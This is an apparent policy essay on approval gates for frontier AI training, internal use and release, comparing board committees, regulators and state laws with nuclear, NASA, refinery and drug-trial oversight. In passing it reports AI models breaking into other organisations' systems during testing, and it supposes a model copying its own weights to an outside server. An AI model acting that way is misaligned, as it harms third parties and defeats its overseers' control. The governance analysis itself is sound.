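On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

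The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. In the first layer, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not hack into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.

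The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee oversees the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and receives reports from all of them. It must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Under this arrangement, the board has oversight but does not have to approve training, internal use or release.

The duty to ensure that the company fixes problems goes further than a right to receive reports. If the auditor found that M's training environment had an unguarded connection to the internet, a committee that took its duty seriously might insist that managers pause the run until they had closed the connection. The accord would support that demand, but only after somebody had found the fault and reported it. If M's run has a danger that nobody has noticed, or one that managers have noticed and accepted, the fourth layer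 gives the committee no occasion to refuse the run.

The commitments are voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also leaves open what an auditor must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead the public, could still punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. That would be easy if a company never appointed a committee, but hard if the committee met, read the reports and asked for nothing, because the accord does not define good oversight.

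The White House later announced dates, after meeting with the signatories on 3 December. The companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for the board committee is softer: the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. The committees' first task is therefore to check whether the other three layers exist.

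By early December, only two of the six companies had publicly identified a board-level committee that might fit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power over releases than the fourth layer requires, but it may not be independent in the accord's sense because OpenAI's two boards overlap. Anthropic's safety and risk committee appeared in the October filing, but Reuters did not connect the committee with the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named a committee.

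### When the board hears about it afterwards

People who want a veto reply that a board that only reviews learns of a step after managers have taken it. Suppose the company developing M has Anthropic's rules and publishes a Risk Report on 1 March. M's reinforcement learning run lasts from mid-March to late April, and staff start using M in May. The next report may not come out until 1 September, and it need not cover M if the company hasn't released M by then and nobody has judged it significantly riskier than earlier models. Trustees might hear about the run sooner in their regular briefings, but they would have no vote on it.

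If someone judges M significantly riskier, the company has 30 days from that judgment to publish an analysis, and staff can keep using M in the meantime. In its next Risk Report, the company must then discuss whether the decision to deploy M internally still appears reasonable. This review can improve the next decision, but it could not recover M's weights if M had copied them to an outside server months earlier.

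Defenders of executive decision-making can answer that a review affects decisions before it takes place. Amodei and the RSO know that directors, trustees and at least 200 employees will read the full report, and that staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. An executive who expects that many informed readers will probably take more care. The prospect of review works best against carelessness, and less well when executives have weighed the danger and sincerely believe that going ahead is right, because they expect the readers to agree. A director with a veto would be most useful in that situation, because the disagreement is about how much risk to accept and more care by the executives wouldn't settle it.

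Williams and Freund suggest a compromise in which Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would impose relatively little burden and make executives noticeably more accountable. It avoids much of the objection to a board veto, because directors would vote only a few times a year, on finished test results, and would leave daily changes to engineers. The proposal would not cover training, and Anthropic had not adopted it by version 3.4.

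Choosing the level would be difficult. A natural candidate is the threshold in Anthropic's policy for models that can automate AI research, but the company revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Directors approve changes to the definition, but the chief executive and the RSO propose them, and the company's staff run the tests that show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A board that had to approve every model above the threshold would still depend on management to tell it which models those were.

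## The case for putting the approval outside the company

A board that must approve a company's most dangerous models is still part of that company, and supporters of an outside approver think no division of work between directors and executives can change that. Directors answer to the people who elect them, and outsiders whose systems a badly contained model might attack have no vote. Under Delaware law, those outsiders also can't sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

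Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-ins happened during testing or training. Even a perfect board at one of these companies would have left the public exposed to the other three companies' models.

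The argument rests mainly on competition. Suppose the directors of the company developing M hold back its reinforcement learning run for six weeks while engineers rebuild the test environment, and a rival with a weaker environment starts its run on time. Dario Amodei, who postponed the pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least that long, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the law made the rival rebuild its environment too, the delay would still cost money, but the careful company would no longer fall behind.

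Anthropic's history supports putting the approval outside the company. If a rule had bound every leading developer, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop its pledge on safeguards in February 2026.

### From notice to licence

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could build such a rule in stages. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, starts from four duties that governments had begun to impose or consider and tightens each one as models become more capable.

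At first, a company would only have to notify the government before a large training run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, describing the capabilities it expected, its security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. At that stage, a run would not go ahead unless the company satisfied the regulator that the risks were low enough.

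The second duty is to protect the model's weights from theft, and the third is to make undeclared training runs hard to hide. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports of how companies used the chips. They could also send coded challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

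Under the fourth duty, companies would begin by sharing their own test results, then independent bodies would test the models, and finally a regulator would decide whether to authorise release. The regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first. Belfield suggests that governments enforce this by allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

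The proposal uses training compute to decide which runs need review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on huge, concentrated data centres. The plan also has no separate approval for internal use. A regulator would approve M's training and M's release, but between those approvals M could spend months writing code for its successor.

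### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. By 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. The essay outlines five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. The table is based on the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Hot Air is a conservative blog that opposes the plan, but its account agrees with Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

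| Principle | What a developer must do | What the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a new frontier model before training or internal use as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Receive sensitive material that the company need not publish |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to mandatory tests of dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control | Block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable |
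| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like that of employees | Supply the evaluators or license private ones |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | Lengthen the wait |
| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities | Set the standards and block models that fall short |

The speed limit fills the gap that Belfield left. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. People would have two or three months to study model M before it could help build the next model, although M could probably do safety and security work in the meantime. The limit is a compulsory pause rather than an approval gate, because it ends on a set date whether or not anybody is satisfied with M.

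Amodei's principles on testing and pacing come closer to a licence. A bill would still have to settle whether M's run must wait for the agency's approval or can go ahead unless the agency objects. Under the second arrangement, if the agency had too few staff to review runs in time, they would go ahead by default.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own speed limit, a wait of only 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for the law. The difference is consistent with the case for binding rules, because a company can wait longer without falling behind if its competitors must wait too. A less flattering explanation also fits: Anthropic can advocate a 90-day rule without being bound by it until Congress passes it.

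A point made by Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, supports that second explanation. He agreed with many of the proposals, but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay asks for nearly the opposite on both points. Whether Anthropic backs a bill containing Amodei's principles will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

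### What current law requires

Current laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require companies to assess risks, publish their procedures and report to officials. The European rules also specify who inside the company should be responsible. None of these laws requires a developer to get an outsider's consent before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it.

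Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the Act's compute threshold. The notification can come before training begins, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it.

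The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further into their internal affairs. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They must make particular executives responsible for managing those risks and assign another executive, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor that work. A board committee or an independent body oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that it works. The code therefore requires a decision before work proceeds, but the company makes it, and the overseeing committee need not vote on it. The signatory normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release, but does not need the office's approval.

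California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest any of the American laws comes to a checkpoint before internal use. But the company chooses who carries out the review and what result would stop the project, and the law sets no condition for starting a training run.

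SB 53's other duties concern information. Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and confidentially send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. A company that breaks the commitments in its own framework faces financial penalties. California could therefore act if M's developer promised a review and skipped it, but it would have a much harder case if the developer held the review and approved a reckless plan.

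New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Developers must publish frameworks, report on their models, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will learn of some dangers sooner than California does, but developers don't need its approval to train a model, use it internally or release it. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which may reveal that a company has ignored its own procedures, but the company doesn't need the auditor's agreement to start a training run.

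Anthropic supported all three state measures as transparency bills, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that written assessments can restrain an unwilling company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he expects that any company could write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. He would like independent audits of the assessments, but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. A duty to publish doesn't settle who decides, but giving an approver the power to refuse would.

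### The testing of GPT-5.6

The United States came closest to a government approval step in July 2026, before OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to the public. Officials were worried about how well such models could find weaknesses in computer code. In late June, OpenAI limited its preview to a small group of trusted partners in the United States at the government's request. Officials tested the model and raised concerns, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "made many changes" as a result. The Trump administration then approved a wide launch, according to NDTV.

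The White House denies that this was an approval, because companies submit their models voluntarily. That is formally correct, but in practice it worked like a release gate: OpenAI held the launch for the officials and changed the model before they were satisfied. Because participation is voluntary, a company can decline next time, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had launched without the officials' agreement. Altman's account does not identify the changes, so it is hard to tell how much safer the testing made the model.

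Anthropic's experience suggests that the US government can impose restrictions on AI companies as well as make requests. The company began restoring access to its most powerful models after the government lifted a restriction on releasing them to foreigners.

Both cases concerned access for people outside the company. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Even an excellent government review of the launch might have had no effect on that attack.

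### Speed, expertise and secrecy

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, calls an outside approver a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in line for tests, and says US aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

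The comparison is weaker for frontier training runs than for most products, because there are so few runs. Belfield expected only a handful of companies to attempt them, and only once or twice a year. Each run also takes a lot of planning, so a regulator could review it while the company was still preparing. GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks of its restricted preview, but that review was informal, and a legal process with written reasons and appeals would probably take longer. Sacks's objection is strongest for changes in the middle of a run. If a part-time board can't keep up with engineers who rewrite the scoring software during a run, an agency in Washington is even less likely to, unless it has someone on site.

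That is the purpose of embedded evaluators, an idea Amodei models on bank supervision. But there may not be enough suitable people. Hot Air claims that nobody outside the leading companies has the expertise, and that Anthropic and its allies have funded or built most of the organisations that could supply evaluators. The blog argues this with a good deal of insinuation, but the practical problem is real. If the approver must hire from the industry or license groups that the industry pays, it could become dependent on the companies it judges. Using government employees would reduce this dependence, if the agency could pay enough to attract them.

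A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to judge these models. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades and that rules written too early might be badly designed. He recommended that companies try rough safety practices and revise them quickly, and that policymakers allow for this.

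Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

This ignorance would hamper a board committee just as much, so it is no reason to prefer a committee to a regulator. But it does make the burden of proof important. If a regulator can't tell whether M's run is safe, it must refuse the run under Belfield's final stage, but must let it go ahead under a rule that allows it to block only a proven danger.

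Secrecy is another obstacle, because any outsider who sees a training plan could leak it. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. But secrecy is also a reason to involve an outsider. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its postponed training run, so the public has only the company's word for the delay. An inspector could confirm the delay without publishing anything about the model.

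### China and the White House

American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Hot Air doubts that they would ever admit Western auditors. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In response, Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead, so his proposal depends heavily on whether the export controls work.

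Trump also prefers companies to police themselves, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would endanger the public.

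Congress may become more receptive to requiring outside approval, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some legislators consider approval too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

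### Using an outside approver alongside a board

A board committee would decide whether the company should take the risk of a training run, and a regulator would decide whether the public should have to bear that risk. The run could go ahead only if both approved.

For M, managers would first take their safety case to the committee. If the directors approved it, they would sign it and send it to the agency, which would see fewer weak cases and know who had vouched for each one. If engineers wanted to give M internet access in the third week, the committee or an executive it had named could quickly decide whether the original approval still applied. An embedded evaluator would tell the agency about the change, and the agency could step in if it disagreed. This would keep the agency out of daily engineering while preventing the company from substantially changing an approved run without the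 agency's knowledge.

California could already enforce part of this arrangement under SB 53, which penalises companies that break their published frameworks. If a developer's framework said that no frontier training run starts without the committee's recorded consent, and managers started one without it, the state could penalise the company without having to assess the model. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to do so publicly.

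Two approvers may each rely too much on the other. Directors might sign a doubtful safety case because the agency will check it, and the agency might trust a case because the directors signed it. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI safety law. Directors would then still have a financial reason to read M's safety case closely, whatever they expected the agency to decide.

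## How nuclear plants, spaceflight, refineries and drug trials stage their approvals

In Britain, a nuclear operator's most hazardous steps need two approvals. The operator's own committees endorse a safety case, and then a regulator decides whether the work may continue. Spaceflight, oil refining and drug trials divide the authority differently. In each of these fields, written rules specify when work must stop and what the reviewers must examine. AI companies' frameworks often leave both vague.

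### Hold points at British nuclear sites

A hold point is a stage beyond which the operator may not go until the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) releases it. The legal basis is a set of 36 standard conditions attached to site licences, reprinted in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Under the conditions on building, commissioning, modifying and dismantling a plant, the operator divides the work into stages where appropriate and prepares documents to justify its safety. If ONR specifies a stage, the operator may not begin it without ONR's written consent, which ONR can later withdraw. ONR can also order a halt to construction or to a modification, and the operator then needs consent to resume.

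When the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licensed the Sizewell C site in May 2024, the licence did not allow the company to start nuclear construction. The company would have to seek permission for that and for each later key stage, up to commercial operation and beyond (ONR, 2024).

Hold points differ in legal force. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for inspectors, distinguishes "primary" powers, which come from the licence, from "derived" powers, which the operator's own procedures grant to ONR. Ignoring a primary power is a criminal offence. A derived power has no statutory basis, but if the operator disregards it, ONR can use its primary powers instead. For less significant steps, an email or the minutes of a meeting can be enough to release the hold.

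ONR can also relax a hold as it gains confidence in an operator. At Hinkley Point C, it used its primary powers in November 2024 to consent to the installation of the first unit's reactor vessel. It used a lighter procedure for the second unit and took much less time, because the first installation had given inspectors confidence in the operator's arrangements, as ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) explains. An AI company could argue for similar treatment after a well-run training run, but with less justification, because M's successor is meant to be more capable than M, whereas the second reactor at Hinkley Point has the same design as the first.

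Some hold points come long before any radioactive material reaches the site. ONR's guide says inspectors may control these early stages to keep the operator from ruling out safer options. Suppose an operator pours the foundations before settling the cooling system's layout. If inspectors later prefer a safer layout, the operator can argue that breaking up the concrete would cost more than the added safety is worth. An AI company can make the same argument after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on pre-training M. That is a reason to have a gate before pre-training, even though M can't yet harm anyone.

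Operators should send ONR a safety case only after their final internal committee has approved it. If a project is urgent, inspectors may read a mature draft, but they give no formal feedback on it, so that they don't influence or undermine the company's own review. The company's committee must therefore decide before it knows what the regulator thinks, which makes it less likely that each approver will rely on the other. ONR usually advises operators to allow three months for its review.

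### One reactor from fuel loading to full power

Flamanville 3, a reactor on the Normandy coast, shows how such a sequence works. EDF, the French state electricity company, operates the reactor. The nuclear safety authority was called ASN until a merger in 2025 and is now called ASNR.

EDF applied in June 2021 for permission to commission the reactor. ASN agreed in May 2024, after nearly 600 inspections during construction (ASN, 2024). EDF could then load fuel and begin tests, but ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) required further consent for three later steps: starting the first chain reaction, exceeding 25 percent power and exceeding 80 percent power.

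| Step | EDF's application | Consent | Who gave it | EDF took the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel and begin tests | 4 June 2021 | 7 May 2024 | ASN's five commissioners | From May 2024 |
| First chain reaction | 30 August 2024 | 2 September 2024 | ASN's president | 3 September 2024 |
| Exceed 25% power | 21 to 29 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Deputy director general, for ASNR's president | April 2025 |
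| Exceed 80% power | 2 to 11 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Deputy director general, for ASNR's president | By 14 December 2025 |

The five commissioners, including the president, approved the whole plan and chose the points where EDF had to stop. After that, each step needed only one signature. The president consented to the first chain reaction, and a deputy director general, acting on the president's behalf, consented to the two increases in power. A board committee could divide its work with executives in the same way, by approving the plan for M's training once and naming the person who must sign before each reserved step.

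ASN also specified in advance what each application had to contain. To exceed 25 percent power, EDF had to show that the system protecting the reactor core was available and supply the results of the physics tests up to that level. It also had to attach any opinion from its internal procedure for approving those results. To exceed 80 percent, EDF also had to list every defect in safety-related equipment that it hadn't fully corrected, explain why each repair could wait, and give a date for it.

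An approval step need not delay a project for long if reviewers follow the work and receive most of the evidence early. At Flamanville 3, EDF had to submit a first version of its file for the 80 percent step after tests at 60 percent power, which the reactor reached in July 2025 according to the timeline in Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France's first generation III+ EPR*. This probably helped ASNR decide within ten days of the formal request in December. EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025) puts the reactor at full power two days after the consent. The earlier consent for the chain reaction was even faster. EDF sent the required information on a Friday and ASN agreed on the Monday (ASN, 2024).

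The May 2024 decision also covers changes after consent. If an unexpected problem threatened the first chain reaction, EDF had to tell ASN quickly and describe the repair it planned. If ASN notified EDF that it considered the repair significant, the consent lapsed and EDF needed a new one. Under a similar clause, adding internet access to M's run in the third week would void the approval if the approver considered the change significant.

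The written reasons for each consent are brief. ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), which covers the 80 percent step, is two pages long. It finds EDF's evidence satisfactory and reports that spot checks revealed nothing to cast doubt on the reactor's fitness to continue. The public can see who decided and when, but can't judge from this document how closely anyone examined the tests. The gates also did not guarantee good daily work. In its annual report for 2024, ASN concluded that EDF had commissioned the reactor under good safety conditions, but that the first months showed a need for stronger oversight and control of operations.

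### Matching the approver to the hazard

Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's (DOE's) laboratories and weapons plants. Before certain facility start-ups, a team carries out a readiness review of the equipment, procedures and staff. The current rules, in DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), apply to the two most hazardous classes of facility and specify who must approve each kind of start-up.

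| Start-up or restart on a DOE site | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| First start-up of a reactor | The Secretary of Energy or a designee |
| First start-up of another new nuclear facility | The DOE official who approves safety analyses, or a designee |
| Restart after DOE ordered a shutdown for safety reasons | The DOE official who approves safety analyses, or a designee |
| Restart after more than 24 months | A senior official of the contractor |
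| Restart after a major modification | A senior official of the contractor |

The contractor should give at least 90 days' notice before the review. A DOE team normally spends a week reading documents, a week on site watching demonstrations and interviewing staff, and a week writing its report. It separates faults the contractor must correct before start-up from those that can wait under an approved plan. Dissenting members can add a minority opinion. The approving official then authorises the start-up in a written memorandum.

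In DOE start-up reviews, the reviewers and the approver are different people. The leader of a review team may not review work they are directly responsible for, but the official who approves the start-up can belong to the management chain that wants the facility running. An AI company could copy this arrangement without giving its reviewers a veto. An executive would still decide on M's run, but only after a team from outside the project had reported on it.

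The 2026 order also shows how easily an organisation can weaken a gate. Under the previous version, DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), readiness reviews also covered a third, less hazardous class of facility. The new order raised the time after which a shutdown normally counts as extended from 12 months to 24. For the more hazardous facilities, it moved approval of restarts after a substantial modification from DOE officials to the contractor. The previous version also barred all members of a DOE team from reviewing their own work, whereas ordinary members now need only avoid this as far as possible.

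After these changes, the contractor's senior official decides on restarts that the contractor has an interest in making. DOE may have had good reasons for the changes, such as removing reviews that rarely found anything. In an AI company, whoever can change the list of approvers has as much influence over approvals as the people on it. This is a reason to require the board's consent to any change in the list, even if the board approves no training runs itself.

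### How refineries decide which changes count

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the federal process safety rule in 1992. It requires American refineries, chemical plants and other companies with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to approve each stage themselves, without a regulator's consent for each start-up like the one ONR gives.

Under the rule's section on management of change, a company must follow a written procedure before it changes a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. It must consider the technical basis for the change, the effect on safety and health, any new instructions operators will need, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn-out pump with another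 that meets the same specification without a review, but if the new pump runs at a higher pressure than the specification allows, the company must complete the review first.

Companies must also carry out a pre-startup safety review for new facilities and for modifications large enough to require a change in the plant's process safety information. That information is the written record of the chemicals on site, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the equipment. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, the company must confirm that the construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place and the operators have completed their training. For a new facility, the company must also have completed a hazard analysis and dealt with its recommendations.

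This method lets an engineer decide whether a change needs a review by comparing it with a document, without having to estimate how dangerous the change is. For M, the document could be a run specification that lists its tools, network access, permitted kinds of task and maximum compute. If engineers repair a fault in the scoring software and the repaired version still meets the specification, they can carry on. If they want to give M a tool that isn't on the list, the run waits for a review. This would partly answer the objection that directors cannot follow a run that changes every day, because most daily changes would never reach them.

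The method depends on a precise specification. If the specification only requires M to use "appropriate tools", almost anything counts as a replacement in kind. DOE's 2024 order used broader tests for a substantial modification, such as whether the change introduced an unanalysed hazard that called for new safety controls. Such a test catches dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the specification, but applying it again requires judgment.

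Companies can also avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones. ONR warns its inspectors about this in its guide to design changes, and expects operators to consider the combined effect of related modifications and, where appropriate, put them in a single proposal. An AI team might add a code editor one week, a web browser the next and stored passwords the third. Each addition could look minor, but together they would give M the means to act on other people's systems. ONR's *LC21*, an inspection guide from April 2026, adds that operators should consider worst-case outcomes when they classify work during commissioning.

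The OSHA rule's main weakness is that the company chooses who authorises a change, and that person may also be responsible for production. BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, was subject to the rule. OSHA can penalise a company that skips a required review, but by then the plant may already have started up.

### NASA's separate line of engineers

NASA divides a spaceflight project into phases, from early studies through design and construction to operation. The project needs approval at a key decision point before it can enter the next phase. The agency's associate administrator, its highest-ranking career official, normally decides for the most expensive projects and those that carry people. The head of the relevant division decides for smaller ones. A board of experts from outside the project first assesses its progress, but only advises. The official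 then records the decision in a signed memorandum.

At a flight readiness review shortly before launch, the managers responsible for the spacecraft, rocket, launch site and other parts of the mission present the remaining problems and certify whether their part is ready. People who know each system check it, while one senior official remains responsible for the decision to proceed.

NASA changed who could challenge such decisions after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA adopted a version of this, called technical authority. Project managers answer for budgets and deadlines, while designated engineers, safety specialists and medical officers report through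 a separate chain to chiefs at headquarters. If the two sides disagree, either can take the dispute as far as the head of NASA.

When a decision leaves a risk to human life, NASA's rules require the technical authorities to find the risk acceptable, the people who will bear it (or their representatives) to consent to it, and the responsible manager to formally accept it. Astronauts can speak for themselves at a review, but AI companies have no comparable way to obtain consent from the people who would bear the risk. Hugging Face's customers, for example, had no representative when OpenAI planned its tests.

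NASA's administrator can overrule officials who hold technical authority. At the flight readiness review for the shuttle Discovery in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that the shuttle should not fly. They feared that insulating foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

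The objection reached Griffin, who had the power to act on it, and he had to overrule two senior officials openly. The safe landing doesn't prove that he was right, since a bad risk can turn out well. The availability of the space station made it easier for the officials to accept his decision. A safety officer who objected to M's run might also accept being overruled if the company had a reliable way to contain a failure, but would have much more reason to appeal if it had none.

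### Stopping rules in drug trials

In a large drug trial, the people with the most to gain from the results often don't see them until the end. Patients, their doctors and the company's trial staff don't know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a comparison treatment. An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician without a significant financial interest in the outcome, reviews the unblinded results during the trial and can recommend that the company continue, change or stop it.

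The committee works under a charter written before it sees any comparative results. Without fixed rules, repeated checks of the data can mislead even honest researchers. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the company will declare success if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Checking the results five times at equal intervals, instead of once, raises the chance of a false success from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

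The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule in 1979 that corrects for this. For example, in a heart trial that will end after 300 deaths, the committee might check the results after 100, 200 and 300. It can recommend stopping early for success after 100 deaths only if the probability of so strong a result from an ineffective drug is below about 0.0005. The limit is about 0.014 after 200 deaths and about 0.045 at the end. These limits keep the overall chance of a false success at 5 percent. The early limits are strict because little evidence has accumulated. The final limit is close to the usual standard, so the earlier checks only slightly reduce the trial's chance of detecting a real benefit.

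Committees can act on weaker evidence when a drug appears to cause harm. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Among patients who received either of two of the drugs, 56 of 730 died, compared with 22 of 725 who received a placebo. On the monitoring committee's advice, the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989. Many doctors had expected the drugs to save lives, which is a good reason to let people outside the project see the results first.

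A monitoring committee only gives advice, however. The company or the trial's leaders decide whether to accept it, and patients normally continue to receive treatment in the meantime. The approval gates come earlier. An ethics board must approve a trial before researchers enrol anyone, and in the United States a company planning the first human tests of a drug must also give the Food and Drug Administration 30 days to object.

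Some early cancer trials also set conditions for each dose increase. In the common "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next group can receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and researchers raise it only if all three avoid a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the increases stop. An AI company could similarly train M in steps and write down beforehand which results would prevent the next step.

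### The parts of a working gate

These systems regulate very different dangers, but each specifies what starts a review and who examines the evidence. They differ more in who decides and what happens if that person or body doesn't respond.

| System | What starts the review | Who examines the evidence | Who decides | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hold point | A stage that ONR has specified | The operator's committees, then ONR's inspectors | ONR | Work waits |
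| DOE readiness review | An event listed in the order | A team that does not run the facility | The official named in the order | Start-up waits |
| NASA key decision point | The end of a project phase | Experts from outside the project | A senior NASA official | The next phase waits |
| Pre-startup safety review | A new plant or a change to its safety information | People the company chooses | A person the company chooses | Dangerous chemicals stay out |
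| Data monitoring committee | A date or number of events fixed in advance | Independent doctors and statisticians | The company or trial leaders | The trial usually continues |

A written trigger prevents managers from deciding case by case whether to have a review. Fixing the contents of the review file in advance prevents them from submitting only the favourable evidence and protects them from reviewers who keep asking for one more test. The decision needs a date and a name so that investigators can later establish who knew what.

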